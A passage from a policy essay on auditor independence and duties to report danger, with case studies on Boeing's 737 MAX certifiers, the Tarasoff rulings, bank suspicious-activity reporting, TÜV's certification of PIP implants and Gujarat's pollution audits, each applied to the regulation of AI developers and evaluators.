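In November 2016, when certification of the MAX was at its busiest, Boeing surveyed its certifiers. Of the more than 520 who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 80% of that group had perceived it more than once. Twenty-nine percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of acting for both Boeing and the FAA.

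These figures do not show how many people gave in to pressure, or how many approved something they thought unsafe. People who had experienced pressure may also have been more willing to answer. But the survey is a rare record of how employees felt before the disaster could affect their memories.

Muilenburg told Congress that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. Many certifiers must therefore have known how to report it but been afraid to, so explaining the process again would not have helped them.

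The FAA's own staff had similar fears. In a February 2020 draft survey of its safety staff, 49% thought the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason employees didn't report them. Of those in the service that certifies aircraft, 56% thought outsiders had too much influence on the agency and that this was affecting safety. Moving certifiers from Boeing to the FAA would remove Boeing's control over their pay, but they could still face other kinds of pressure.

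### The 2020 reform

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020. It requires the FAA to approve each new certifier a manufacturer selects, and forbids the manufacturer to stop certifiers from talking to the agency. Manufacturers must also disclose information about safety-critical systems, which makes it harder to keep a system like MCAS obscure. The Act extended existing aviation whistleblower protections to manufacturers' employees.

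The law also made it illegal for supervisors at companies that build airliners to interfere with certifiers' work. Interference includes harassment or threats that a reasonable person would think were meant to influence a certifier improperly, and assigning certifiers other duties that conflict with certification. A supervisor who interferes can personally face a civil penalty. Certifiers must report interference to a company office, which investigates and sends its findings to the FAA.

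This ban punishes managers who make it risky to speak up, while most of the duties examined so far would punish professionals for staying silent. It works best against open threats. Subtler retaliation is harder to prove, because a manager can usually find another explanation for giving a certifier a smaller pay rise eight months after they blocked a design.

The 2024 expert panel found this weakness after interviewing more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA, examining seven surveys and reading over 4,000 pages of company documents. By then, Boeing had over 1,000 people in its certification unit and had moved the unit's management away from the company's design engineers. The panel concluded that this change had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not eliminated them, particularly in decisions about salaries and who would be furloughed first.

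Some certifiers told the panel that managers had changed their behaviour or given them different assignments after they raised concerns. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reported that some employees had not received a pay rise they expected. Boeing responded that it strictly prohibits retaliation.

The new structure was also only partly in effect. Some certifiers hardly dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The company supervisor who influenced a certifier's pay could take part in the annual audit of that person's certification work. Many employees doubted that Boeing's reporting system was anonymous and preferred to complain to their manager, although that manager might end up investigating the complaint.

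The panel's evidence came mainly from interviews, so it cannot show how common retaliation was or whether it had fallen since 2016. Boeing did not give the panel figures on whether its measures to protect certifiers were working. Repeating the 2016 survey would have shown whether the 39% had fallen. AI developers could run such surveys of their safety staff without waiting for a law.

Executives' incentives had changed only slightly. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022. It also heard of cases in which FAA managers had overruled both the certifiers and the FAA team overseeing them by making agreements with Boeing. A certifier who risks a career by refusing approval and is then overruled has little reason to refuse again.

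In a short statement, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for the Design* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the FAA's administrator also gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan, instead of the six months the panel had suggested.

In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA said that in one case a Boeing employee had pressed a certifier to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the certifier had decided that the plane did not meet the standards. This shows that interference continued after the ban, but also that the FAA could discover it. Boeing would pay the fine, which is about as much as the Southwest discount on three aircraft.

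### The FAA returns authority to Boeing

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX after the second crash, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks doing the final checks from September 2025, and that their findings were similar. The FAA therefore let Boeing certify all its new MAX and 787 aircraft again from 20 July 2026, and said its inspectors could focus on finding defects earlier in production.

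The weekly comparison is a sensible way to test in-house certifiers, and an AI regulator could copy it by having its own staff repeat some of a developer's tests. But Boeing's certifiers knew that the FAA was comparing results and that the company's authority depended on the results. They may face more pressure now that the trial is over, especially as Boeing builds more planes. By the summer of 2026, the FAA had raised its limit on MAX production from 38 a month to 47.

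Before issuing an airworthiness certificate, an inspector checks whether a finished plane matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The planes that crashed had a design that was dangerous because of MCAS, and the FAA had already approved it. The weekly turns are therefore weak evidence of whether a certifier would now challenge a new design and tell the FAA if managers disagreed.

The FAA's own final checks were not reliable either, even though the agency was independent of Boeing. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the plane without four bolts needed to secure the panel. The FAA itself had issued that plane's certificate, since Boeing had lost the right to certify MAX aircraft more than four years earlier.

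## Therapists and bank compliance officers who must report danger

Boeing's certifiers often broke no rule by keeping quiet about MCAS, the software involved in both 737 MAX crashes. Therapists in most American states and bank staff have less freedom to stay silent. A therapist who ignores a patient's threat may owe damages to the victim's family, and a British bank employee who ignores signs of money laundering can go to prison. But people can avoid such a duty by not learning what they would have to report, or protect themselves by reporting almost everything.

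### The Tarasoff rulings

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his therapist that he wanted to get a gun and kill Tatiana Tarasoff, who had rejected him. The therapist told the campus police, who detained Poddar but soon released him. Poddar broke off treatment. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later.

Her parents sued the university. In 1974 the California Supreme Court held that therapists must warn anyone their patients foreseeably endanger. It then reheard the case and in 1976 replaced that duty with a broader one to "use reasonable care to protect the intended victim" (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014, *The Tarasoff Rule*). Therapists could meet it by warning the victim, telling the police or taking other reasonable steps. The duty also covered therapists who should have recognised the danger but didn't.

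Most other states followed in some form. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior 2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect potential victims and 17 that only permit them to. The permissive laws shield therapists who break a patient's confidence to prevent violence. Securities lawyers have similar discretion, since they may report some frauds to the SEC but don't have to.

Courts rarely hold therapists liable. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010) found 70 appeal cases between 1985 and 2006, of which plaintiffs won only 6, though this leaves out cases that settled or ended at trial. Therapists seemed safest in states with a mandatory law, probably because such a law can tell them exactly what to do. In California, for example, a therapist now satisfies the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the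 police. Under a law that only permits a warning, a victim's family can still argue afterwards that the therapist should have given one.

A warning also has to reach someone who knows how to handle it. Johnson and colleagues describe a survey of police in Michigan and North Carolina in the late 1990s. Forty-five percent of stations had received at least one warning from a mental health professional, but only 24% of officers said their station had a policy on warning potential victims. An AI regulator that received engineers' reports without a plan for acting on them would have the same problem.

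### Edwards's study of homicide rates

Critics warned from the start that the duty could cause deaths, because patients might hide violent thoughts from a therapist who could call the police. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this in a dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), and later published the study as *Doing Their Duty* (2014).

States passed their laws in different years, so Edwards could compare the change in a state's homicide rate after it passed its law with changes in other states. The data covered 1981 to 2003 and came mainly from death certificates. Edwards adjusted for unemployment, police spending, suicide rates, cocaine use and many other factors, and allowed for each state's own underlying trend.

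Laws requiring therapists to report danger raised homicides by about 5%, or roughly four deaths a year per million people, while laws that only permitted reporting had no clear effect. The increase was about seven percentage points larger when Edwards left out killings by strangers. That fits the theory, since the duty normally applies only when the therapist can identify the likely victim.

Edwards suggests several ways a duty to warn could cause deaths. Patients may conceal violent thoughts or avoid therapy altogether. Therapists may turn away dangerous patients, or avoid asking questions whose answers could create a duty, which Edwards calls "liability-free ignorance". In a 1993 survey, 60% of therapists said patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. But the law exposed therapists to lawsuits, so they had a reason to exaggerate its harm. The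 homicide data can't distinguish between the mechanisms Edwards suggests.

The study includes some good checks. Homicides did not rise in the years just before a law took effect, as they might have if states were reacting to a wave of violence. The laws had almost no apparent effect on manslaughter, robbery or car theft. Laws made by judges also had similar effects to laws passed by legislatures, which are more likely than judges to be responding to crime.

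Even so, an increase of 5% seems too large. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the share were the same in America, killings by this group would have had to rise by about half to raise the total by 5%. That rise would be less extreme if the laws also kept many people out of therapy, but it would still be a very large response to a rule that therapists often misunderstand. In a survey that Johnson and colleagues discuss, 76% of psychologists chose the wrong description of their own state's law.

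Another problem is that about half the states had adopted some version of the duty by 1986, when crack cocaine was spreading through American cities, and Edwards had only rough measures of cocaine use to adjust for it. Researchers also disagree about which states had a mandatory duty. Edwards counted 33, including some where courts had only hinted that they would impose one, while a 2002 review counted 27. Edwards's estimate was also much higher in a January 2010 draft, as recorded in a blog post by Behar (2010), *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*.

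The study gives reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't reliably measure how large the danger is. Therapists may also be able to limit the damage to trust by discussing a warning with the patient before giving it. Those who did so reported that the warning helped the relationship or made no difference, whereas warnings given without that discussion harmed it.

### How a laboratory could avoid knowing

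A law that punished AI safety staff for failing to report a dangerous result would give them another reason, besides Mark Forkner's trial, to keep their doubts out of writing. A manager could cancel the test most likely to trigger a report, or run it only with the model's safeguards on. Just as therapists might turn away violent patients, careful evaluators might refuse to work on the riskiest models and leave them to people who worry less.

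OpenAI has already faced a decision like the one Poddar's therapist faced, though about a user rather than a model. In June 2025 it suspended the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, whose conversations showed a disturbing interest in violence. It did not tell the police, because it saw no evidence of an immediate risk of serious harm to others. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

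Lior favours a duty to warn in such cases but thinks a broad duty could lead AI companies to stop monitoring conversations, since they might not be liable for dangers they didn't know about. Lior thinks courts would probably not accept deliberate ignorance as a defence. *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026), also by Lior, proposes a narrower duty that would begin only after an automated system had flagged a user and a person had reviewed the case. Even this narrower duty would give a company some reason to employ fewer reviewers.

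Avoidance should be easier to prevent in a laboratory than in therapy. No law can make a patient confide in a therapist, but a regulator can require every developer to run specified tests and keep the results. This works only for dangers the regulator already knows about. An engineer who suspects a new kind of failure still has to decide whether to investigate it, and a duty to report makes investigating less attractive.

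### The duty to report suspicious transactions

Banks can see signs of fraud, drug trafficking and terrorism that the police can't. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, but a criminal who knows the limit can make several smaller deposits. Since 1996, banks have also had to file a suspicious activity report on anything they consider suspicious. The rules are deliberately vague about what counts as suspicious, so that criminals can't learn exactly what to avoid.

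In the United Kingdom, individual employees have this duty too. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, employees of banks and other regulated businesses commit a crime if they know or suspect that someone is laundering money and do not report it as soon as practicable. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence also covers people who had reasonable grounds for suspicion but failed to notice them, which makes it riskier to ignore warning signs. Employees who suspected nothing have a defence if their employer did not give them the required training.

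An ordinary employee can satisfy the duty by telling a designated officer within the firm. That officer must decide whether to tell the National Crime Agency, and can commit a separate offence by staying silent. The duty therefore includes both internal escalation and external reporting, unlike the American securities lawyer's duty, which ends at the company's directors. A similar AI law could let an engineer satisfy the duty by telling one named person, who would be personally responsible for deciding whether to inform the regulator.

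### Thomas Haider and MoneyGram

American law puts the duty to report on financial firms, but it can also penalise the individuals who run their compliance programmes. Until 2008, Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, which let customers send money from one outlet to another. Fraudsters used some outlets to collect money from people they had tricked by phone.

In December 2014, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports, fined Haider $1 million. Prosecutors then sued to collect the fine. He argued that only the company could be liable, but in 2016 a judge refused to dismiss the case on that basis. Steptoe's *Former MoneyGram CCO Settles with FinCEN and US Attorney’s Office* reports that he settled in May 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from similar jobs. The case was the first in which FinCEN had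 sued an individual over a compliance role, according to NAFCU's *FinCEN settles with former MoneyGram chief compliance officer*.

Haider admitted failing to close outlets that posed a high risk of fraud and setting up the compliance programme in a way that kept some customers' fraud complaints from the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports. An AI developer could similarly send worrying test results to a team with no duty to report them. A law could forbid this directly, which would be easier to enforce than a general ban on staying ignorant, because an inspector can check who receives which results.

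The case also shows the limits of a compliance officer's power. According to Bethencourt's *US Treasury Department Settles with Former MoneyGram Compliance Chief*, Haider failed to overcome the sales division's resistance to disciplining or dropping suspect outlets. But he was largely responsible for how he organised his own programme.

### Millions of reports

American financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2024, or about 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* reports 4.8 million for the following year. British firms filed 866,616 in the year to March 2025, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), and about 84% came from banks.

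Nobody publishes a good figure for the share of these reports that authorities use. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018 and found that law enforcement had followed up on a median of 4% of their reports. Authorities probably use a larger share than that, because investigators can read a report without contacting the bank. The institute also had an interest in showing that the rules were wasteful.

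Government figures look much better because they measure how much the reports contribute to enforcement. The criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, used bank reporting data in 94% of its investigations in the year to September 2025, according to *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* (Bramwell, 2026). In the UK, suspicious activity reports helped with 36%, by value, of the assets that authorities denied to criminals in the year ending 2023, according to the government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report*. Both figures could be right even if 96% of reports went unread, since a few useful reports can contribute to many cases.

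### How penalties for silence can make reports useless

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models why a bank might report too much. The bank screens transfers and knows how suspicious each one looks, but the government sees only whether the bank filed a report. The government fines the bank for failing to report a transfer that turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. The bank therefore reports a transfer whenever the expected fine for not reporting it is larger than the cost of a report.

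The following numbers are invented, and add a third level of suspicion to the two in Takáts's model. A bank handles 1,000 transfers, and 20 are laundering:

- 20 transfers look very suspicious, and 10 of them are laundering.
- 180 look slightly odd, and 9 of them are laundering.
- 800 look ordinary, and 1 of them is laundering.

Each report costs the bank $50. The authorities catch 10% of unreported laundering and fine the bank each time. With a fine of $5,000, staying silent about a very suspicious transfer has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $250, so the bank reports it. For a slightly odd transfer, the expected cost is $25, so the bank stays silent. Higher fines lead the bank to report weaker suspicions. The table shows the effect of higher fines if investigators have time to examine 20 transfers and can't tell strong reports from weak ones.

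| Fine for silence | What the bank reports | Number of reports | Share that are laundering | Laundering found in 20 investigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 0 | None | 0.4 |
| $5,000 | Very suspicious transfers | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| $50,000 | Slightly odd ones too | 200 | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| $500,000 | Everything | 1,000 | 2% | 0.4 |

With the highest fine, investigators do no better than if the bank had reported nothing, because in both cases they choose transfers at random. The public is worse off than with no reports, since the bank has spent $50,000 writing them.

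A lower fine would discourage the bank from reporting slightly odd transfers, but if the fine is too low, the bank will not screen transfers at all. If screening all 1,000 transfers costs $12,000, a $5,000 fine is too low, because screening would save the bank only $5,000 in expected fines. The fine would have to be about $11,600 to make screening worthwhile, but above $10,000 the bank also reports the slightly odd transfers.

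Takáts proposes charging banks for each report. A $50 fee would raise the bank's cost per report to $100. With a $15,000 fine, screening and reporting the 20 very suspicious transfers costs $14,000 and saves $15,000 in expected fines, so the bank does it. Reporting a slightly odd transfer would save only $75 in expected fines, less than the $100 cost of a report, so the bank doesn't report it. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole, which would keep the incentive without making banks poorer on average.

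He also suggests a safe harbour, under which banks that report well would face no fines for some period. More surprisingly, he concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will investigate more when the harm is greater, which already makes it riskier for a bank not to report. Raising the fine as well could push the bank into reporting everything. Lawmakers worried about catastrophic AI risks would probably be tempted to raise fines.

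Charging safety engineers a fee to raise concerns would be a bad idea, since they already risk their careers by doing so. A regulator could instead require them to describe the evidence and estimate how likely serious harm is. That would take an hour or two, enough to discourage a purely defensive report but not a sincere one.

### Whether a flood of reports can still be searched

Takáts cites American experience as evidence for the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports also rose steeply, while money-laundering prosecutions had been falling since 1999. FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports whether or not they found the conduct suspicious. But prosecutions might have fallen for other reasons, such as investigators moving to terrorism cases after 2001.

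Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that banks filed more reports after inspections, especially when the authorities had followed up with some kind of intervention. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure can therefore produce useful reports if banks had been reporting too little. This is consistent with the model, in which a moderate penalty also helps.

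The main reply to Takáts is that a real report contains more than a yes or no. It includes the people and accounts involved and the reasons for suspicion, so investigators can search for it years later. The National Crime Agency selects the most sensitive reports for investigation and makes most of the rest available to British police. A report that seems useless when a bank files it may become useful when its subject appears in another case.

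Searching a database of reports works best when investigators already have a name to look for. An AI regulator would often need to learn of the danger from the report itself, before the developer released the model. A warning found two years later might help assign blame but could not stop the release.

An AI regulator would have far fewer reports to read than financial regulators do. If 5,000 safety staff and evaluators each filed four a year, it would receive 20,000, fewer than American financial institutions file in two days. It could also ask for details that make reports easier to rank, such as which test the model failed and whether colleagues had repeated the result. For AI, a greater danger than too many reports is probably that people would avoid running tests whose results they might have to report, which would leave the regulator with nothing to find.

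## Inspectors paid by the firms they inspect

An inspector who depends on a company for fees has a reason not to look too hard at it. To address this, American law makes independent directors hire and pay auditors, but in many other fields managers choose and pay the inspector, much as AI developers choose who tests their models. For example, a German certifier approved a French company's breast implants for years while the company filled many of them with industrial silicone. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors routinely reported false readings until researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked.

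### What TÜV Rheinland had to check

Manufacturers of riskier medical devices need a certificate from a notified body to sell them in the EU. A notified body is usually a private organisation that a government has approved to check products against EU law. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), the French implant maker, chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which first approved its quality system in October 1997.

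The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) describes TÜV's duties. TÜV had to audit PIP's quality system (its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants) and visit periodically to make sure PIP followed it. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV, as the notified body, also had to examine the design file. In March 2004 it certified the design, which specified a silicone gel from the American supplier NuSil.

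TÜV could also make surprise visits, carry out tests and demand any information it needed. If the implants no longer met the rules and PIP didn't fix the problem, TÜV had to restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. TÜV could therefore stop sales, a power most outside evaluators of AI models lack.

### How PIP hid the gel

PIP began using an unapproved gel in October 2002. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, PIP deleted its orders for the gel from its purchasing database, and staff hid the gel whenever they heard that an audit was coming. The EU court counted eight TÜV visits between 1998 and 2008, and TÜV had announced all of them in advance.

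PIP, a French maker of breast implants, did not falsify its records of the approved gel. Its purchases of the gel fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none, although it made about 20,000 implants that year that were supposed to contain it. Auditors from TÜV, which PIP paid to inspect it, checked the purchasing department from November 2004. They later told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit, but they did not act on the mismatch between the gel PIP bought and the implants it made. NuSil, the gel's supplier, could have confirmed the mismatch if TÜV had asked how much it had delivered.

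TÜV argued that the comparison was much harder than it looks in hindsight. PIP bought many materials, including seven other NuSil gels, and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, allow for old stock and cancelled orders, and compare the result with the output of one product. Auditors normally check a sample of documents and would do this only if they already suspected something. TÜV also said PIP's implants ruptured about as often as other makers' until late 2009.

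This defence is reasonable for a year in which PIP bought some of the approved gel. It is much weaker for 2004, because purchases had already been falling for two years, so PIP probably did not have enough old stock to make 20,000 implants.

TÜV's relationship with PIP may also have made its auditors less suspicious. Most of them worked for TÜV's French affiliate. A second Cour de cassation ruling, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), upheld findings that these auditors had noticed serious, recurring problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, played them down, and recommended that PIP keep its certification. The affiliate had grown closer to PIP over the years and had set the fee for TÜV's work, although the courts found negligence rather than collusion.

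French health inspectors found the unapproved gel during a two-day visit in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation that month, and a court later convicted its managers of fraud. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants were prone to rupture early, so the French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution.

### The EU court's ruling

PIP was insolvent, so patients sued TÜV. One patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, claimed €40,000 and argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected PIP's invoices and delivery notes. A German appeal court rejected her claim. It held that TÜV's work was not meant to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nothing looked suspicious. Germany's federal court then asked the EU court what the law required of a notified body.

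In February 2017, the EU court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But they did have to be alert, and if they had evidence that a device might break the rules, they had to take all necessary steps to find out whether it could keep its certificate. The court also held that certification was meant to protect patients, but that national law determined when patients could claim damages from a careless certifier.

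Under this ruling, a certifier's duty to investigate depends on the evidence it already has, so a certifier that never opens the purchasing records is less likely to find anything that obliges it to look further. The ruling also caused doubt about the need for surprise visits, according to Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections*.

### Cleared in Germany, liable in France

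The Bundesgerichtshof, a German federal court, followed the EU ruling and decided against Schmitt in *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), the final decision in her case. In *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), it held that TÜV's contract with PIP did not give patients a right to damages. TÜV Rheinland counted more than 240 German decisions dismissing claims against it in *PIP breast implants* (2023), and reported that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims.

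French courts took much longer to settle on an answer. The table combines several lawsuits by different groups of patients and distributors.

| Date | Court | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV is liable |
| 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV is not liable |
| 2018 | Highest civil court | Annuls the 2015 decision and orders a new appeal hearing in Paris |
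| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV is liable in another lawsuit |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV is liable for failures from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Highest civil court | Upholds both findings of fault, but sends questions about the period of liability to an appeal court in Lyon |

In its statement on the February 2021 decision, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) said the obvious gap between gel purchases and production called for surprise checks, which would have exposed the fraud. Three months later, TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* called that court's ruling inconsistent with the EU ruling and with a January 2021 decision by the Versailles appeal court.

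The highest civil court ruled in two more PIP cases in 2024. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, the court again accepted that the certifier could be liable for failing to make surprise inspections. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) still cites those decisions. French law therefore seems settled that a certifier can be liable in such a case, but how much each patient should receive is a separate question.

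The French and German courts applied the same EU directive but relied on different facts. The German case proceeded on the basis that TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records and had no reason for suspicion. French judges had evidence from the criminal investigation that the auditors had checked the purchasing department, where the warning was clearly visible. TÜV might have had a better defence in France if its auditors had checked less, though the sterilisation and complaints problems would still have counted against it.

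The delay and uncertainty hurt patients. TÜV had paid victims €5.8 million when the 2015 decision cleared it, and they were then told to repay the money, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP le certificateur TÜV mis hors de cause*. In February 2021 the Aix court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, as DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported, or about €39 million in total. The court has also set final compensation for a sample of 13 victims, according to Monitoreamos' *Tribunal francés ordenó indemnización a favor de víctimas de prótesis mamarias*.

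The possible liability was far larger. In 2018 a lawyer for PIP victims estimated that compensating 400,000 women at €15,000 each would cost €6 billion, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès*. If TÜV had seen even a 1% chance of paying that much in 2004, its expected loss would have been €60 million, easily enough to justify surprise visits. But no court had yet held it liable for PIP's implants, and it may not have considered the risk.

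### What the EU changed

In 2013, the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make surprise visits at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, made them compulsory, though only once every five years. It also required tests of essential materials in the highest-risk devices and, where appropriate, a check that the quantity of materials matches the number of finished devices, a comparison that would have exposed PIP. A lead auditor can now generally audit the same manufacturer for no more than three years in a row.

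The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body, but shopping around is harder. The manufacturer cannot apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose whether another body has turned it down.

The number of certifiers fell as the rules became stricter. The EU had roughly 80 notified bodies certifying medical devices in the early 2010s, but only about 20 had approval under the new regulation when it took effect. By 2025 there were about 50. Stricter standards were probably a major cause of the fall, but all certifiers also had to go through a slow approval process, and British ones lost their status because of Brexit.

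Some of the certifiers that left may have been careless, so the fall in numbers was not all bad. But manufacturers struggled to get certificates in time, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028 to avoid shortages. As with the rating agencies in 2010, regulators relaxed a requirement when too few gatekeepers were available. A strict approval scheme for AI evaluators, who are already scarce, could cause the same problem unless the government first helped to train more of them.

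### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Courts argued for years about what TÜV should have noticed, but nobody could test what a different certifier would have done at PIP. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator for two years on an experiment that tested a change in inspectors' incentives, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

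Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Under the normal system, the plant hires and pays an audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons. They measure air and water pollution and send a report to the plant and the regulator.

The auditors already had something like a professional licence. Each team needed members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

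These safeguards did little, because the regulator did not trust the audit reports and barely reviewed them. Companies went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator ignored the reports, but lost. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

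### How the experiment worked

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system and left the rest under the normal one. They made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
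- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the engineers repeat readings at some plants under the normal system, without warning those plants' auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

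### False readings and pollution

The table shows the share of readings that met the legal limits, according to the auditors and to the engineers who repeated their measurements. I have rounded the figures.

| System | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 85% | 56% |
| New | 67% | 62% |

Under the normal system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Under the new one, false readings fell by about 80%. Auditors under the normal system also tended to report plants as just inside the limit, presumably to avoid attention. For fine particles, an air pollutant, they put 73% of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while repeat checks found only 19% in that range. Under the new system, auditors put 39% of readings in that range and repeat checks found 14%, so some false reporting continued.

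Better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants under the new one. People with the same qualifications, facing the same threat of losing their certification, were more honest when someone other than the plant chose, paid and checked them. This suggests that licensing AI evaluators may not work without checks on what they report.

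The plants also became cleaner. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how much readings normally vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest reports mattered because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants.

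### Which changes mattered

The new system combined random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and repeat checks at every plant, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Accuracy pay began only in the second year, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that it helped on its own. That evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomly choose which auditors under the new system received accuracy pay.

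The higher fee alone probably would not have persuaded auditors to measure properly. The researchers estimated that proper measurement added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the fee rose by only 21,000. An average auditor who stopped inventing readings would have earned about 5,000 rupees less per audit than before, while one who kept inventing them would have earned 21,000 more. Auditors needed another reason to measure, such as the risk that a repeat check would expose them.

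The other parts also depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help an auditor win work even with some repeat checks. Random assignment removes that advantage, but a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, even an honest auditor would have to do less thorough work. A reformer who copied only the cheapest part might therefore get little of the benefit.

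Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment more widely in 2015, but this does not show that the improvement lasted. The experiment ran for only two years, and auditors and plants might find ways around a permanent system as they learn how it works. The researchers paid auditors with money raised for the study. A permanent scheme would need public money or a levy on plants, and companies would have a reason to lobby for a smaller levy.

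### Liability afterwards or checks beforehand

The PIP case is a poor test of whether liability deters careless certifiers, because TÜV could not have known in 2004 how French courts would rule nearly two decades later. Certifiers can now see that missing a fraud may be very expensive, but the EU tightened the rules for their inspections over the same period. If their work has improved, it will be hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed.

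The case does show how slowly liability can work when the harm is hidden. Nobody discovered the unapproved gel for more than seven years, and the courts took much longer to decide who should pay. In Gujarat, a repeat check could expose a false reading within weeks. If an auditor falsified ten readings, and each had an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, there was an 89% chance that engineers would repeat at least one of them.

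Liability is still useful because repeat checks catch only the problems they are designed to find. An engineer who repeated TÜV's review of PIP's written procedures would have seen much the same documents and also missed the gel. The threat of damages gives a certifier a reason to look for dangers that nobody has listed. Repeat checks could also make liability work better by giving courts evidence of carelessness before anyone is hurt.

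### Where AI testing differs

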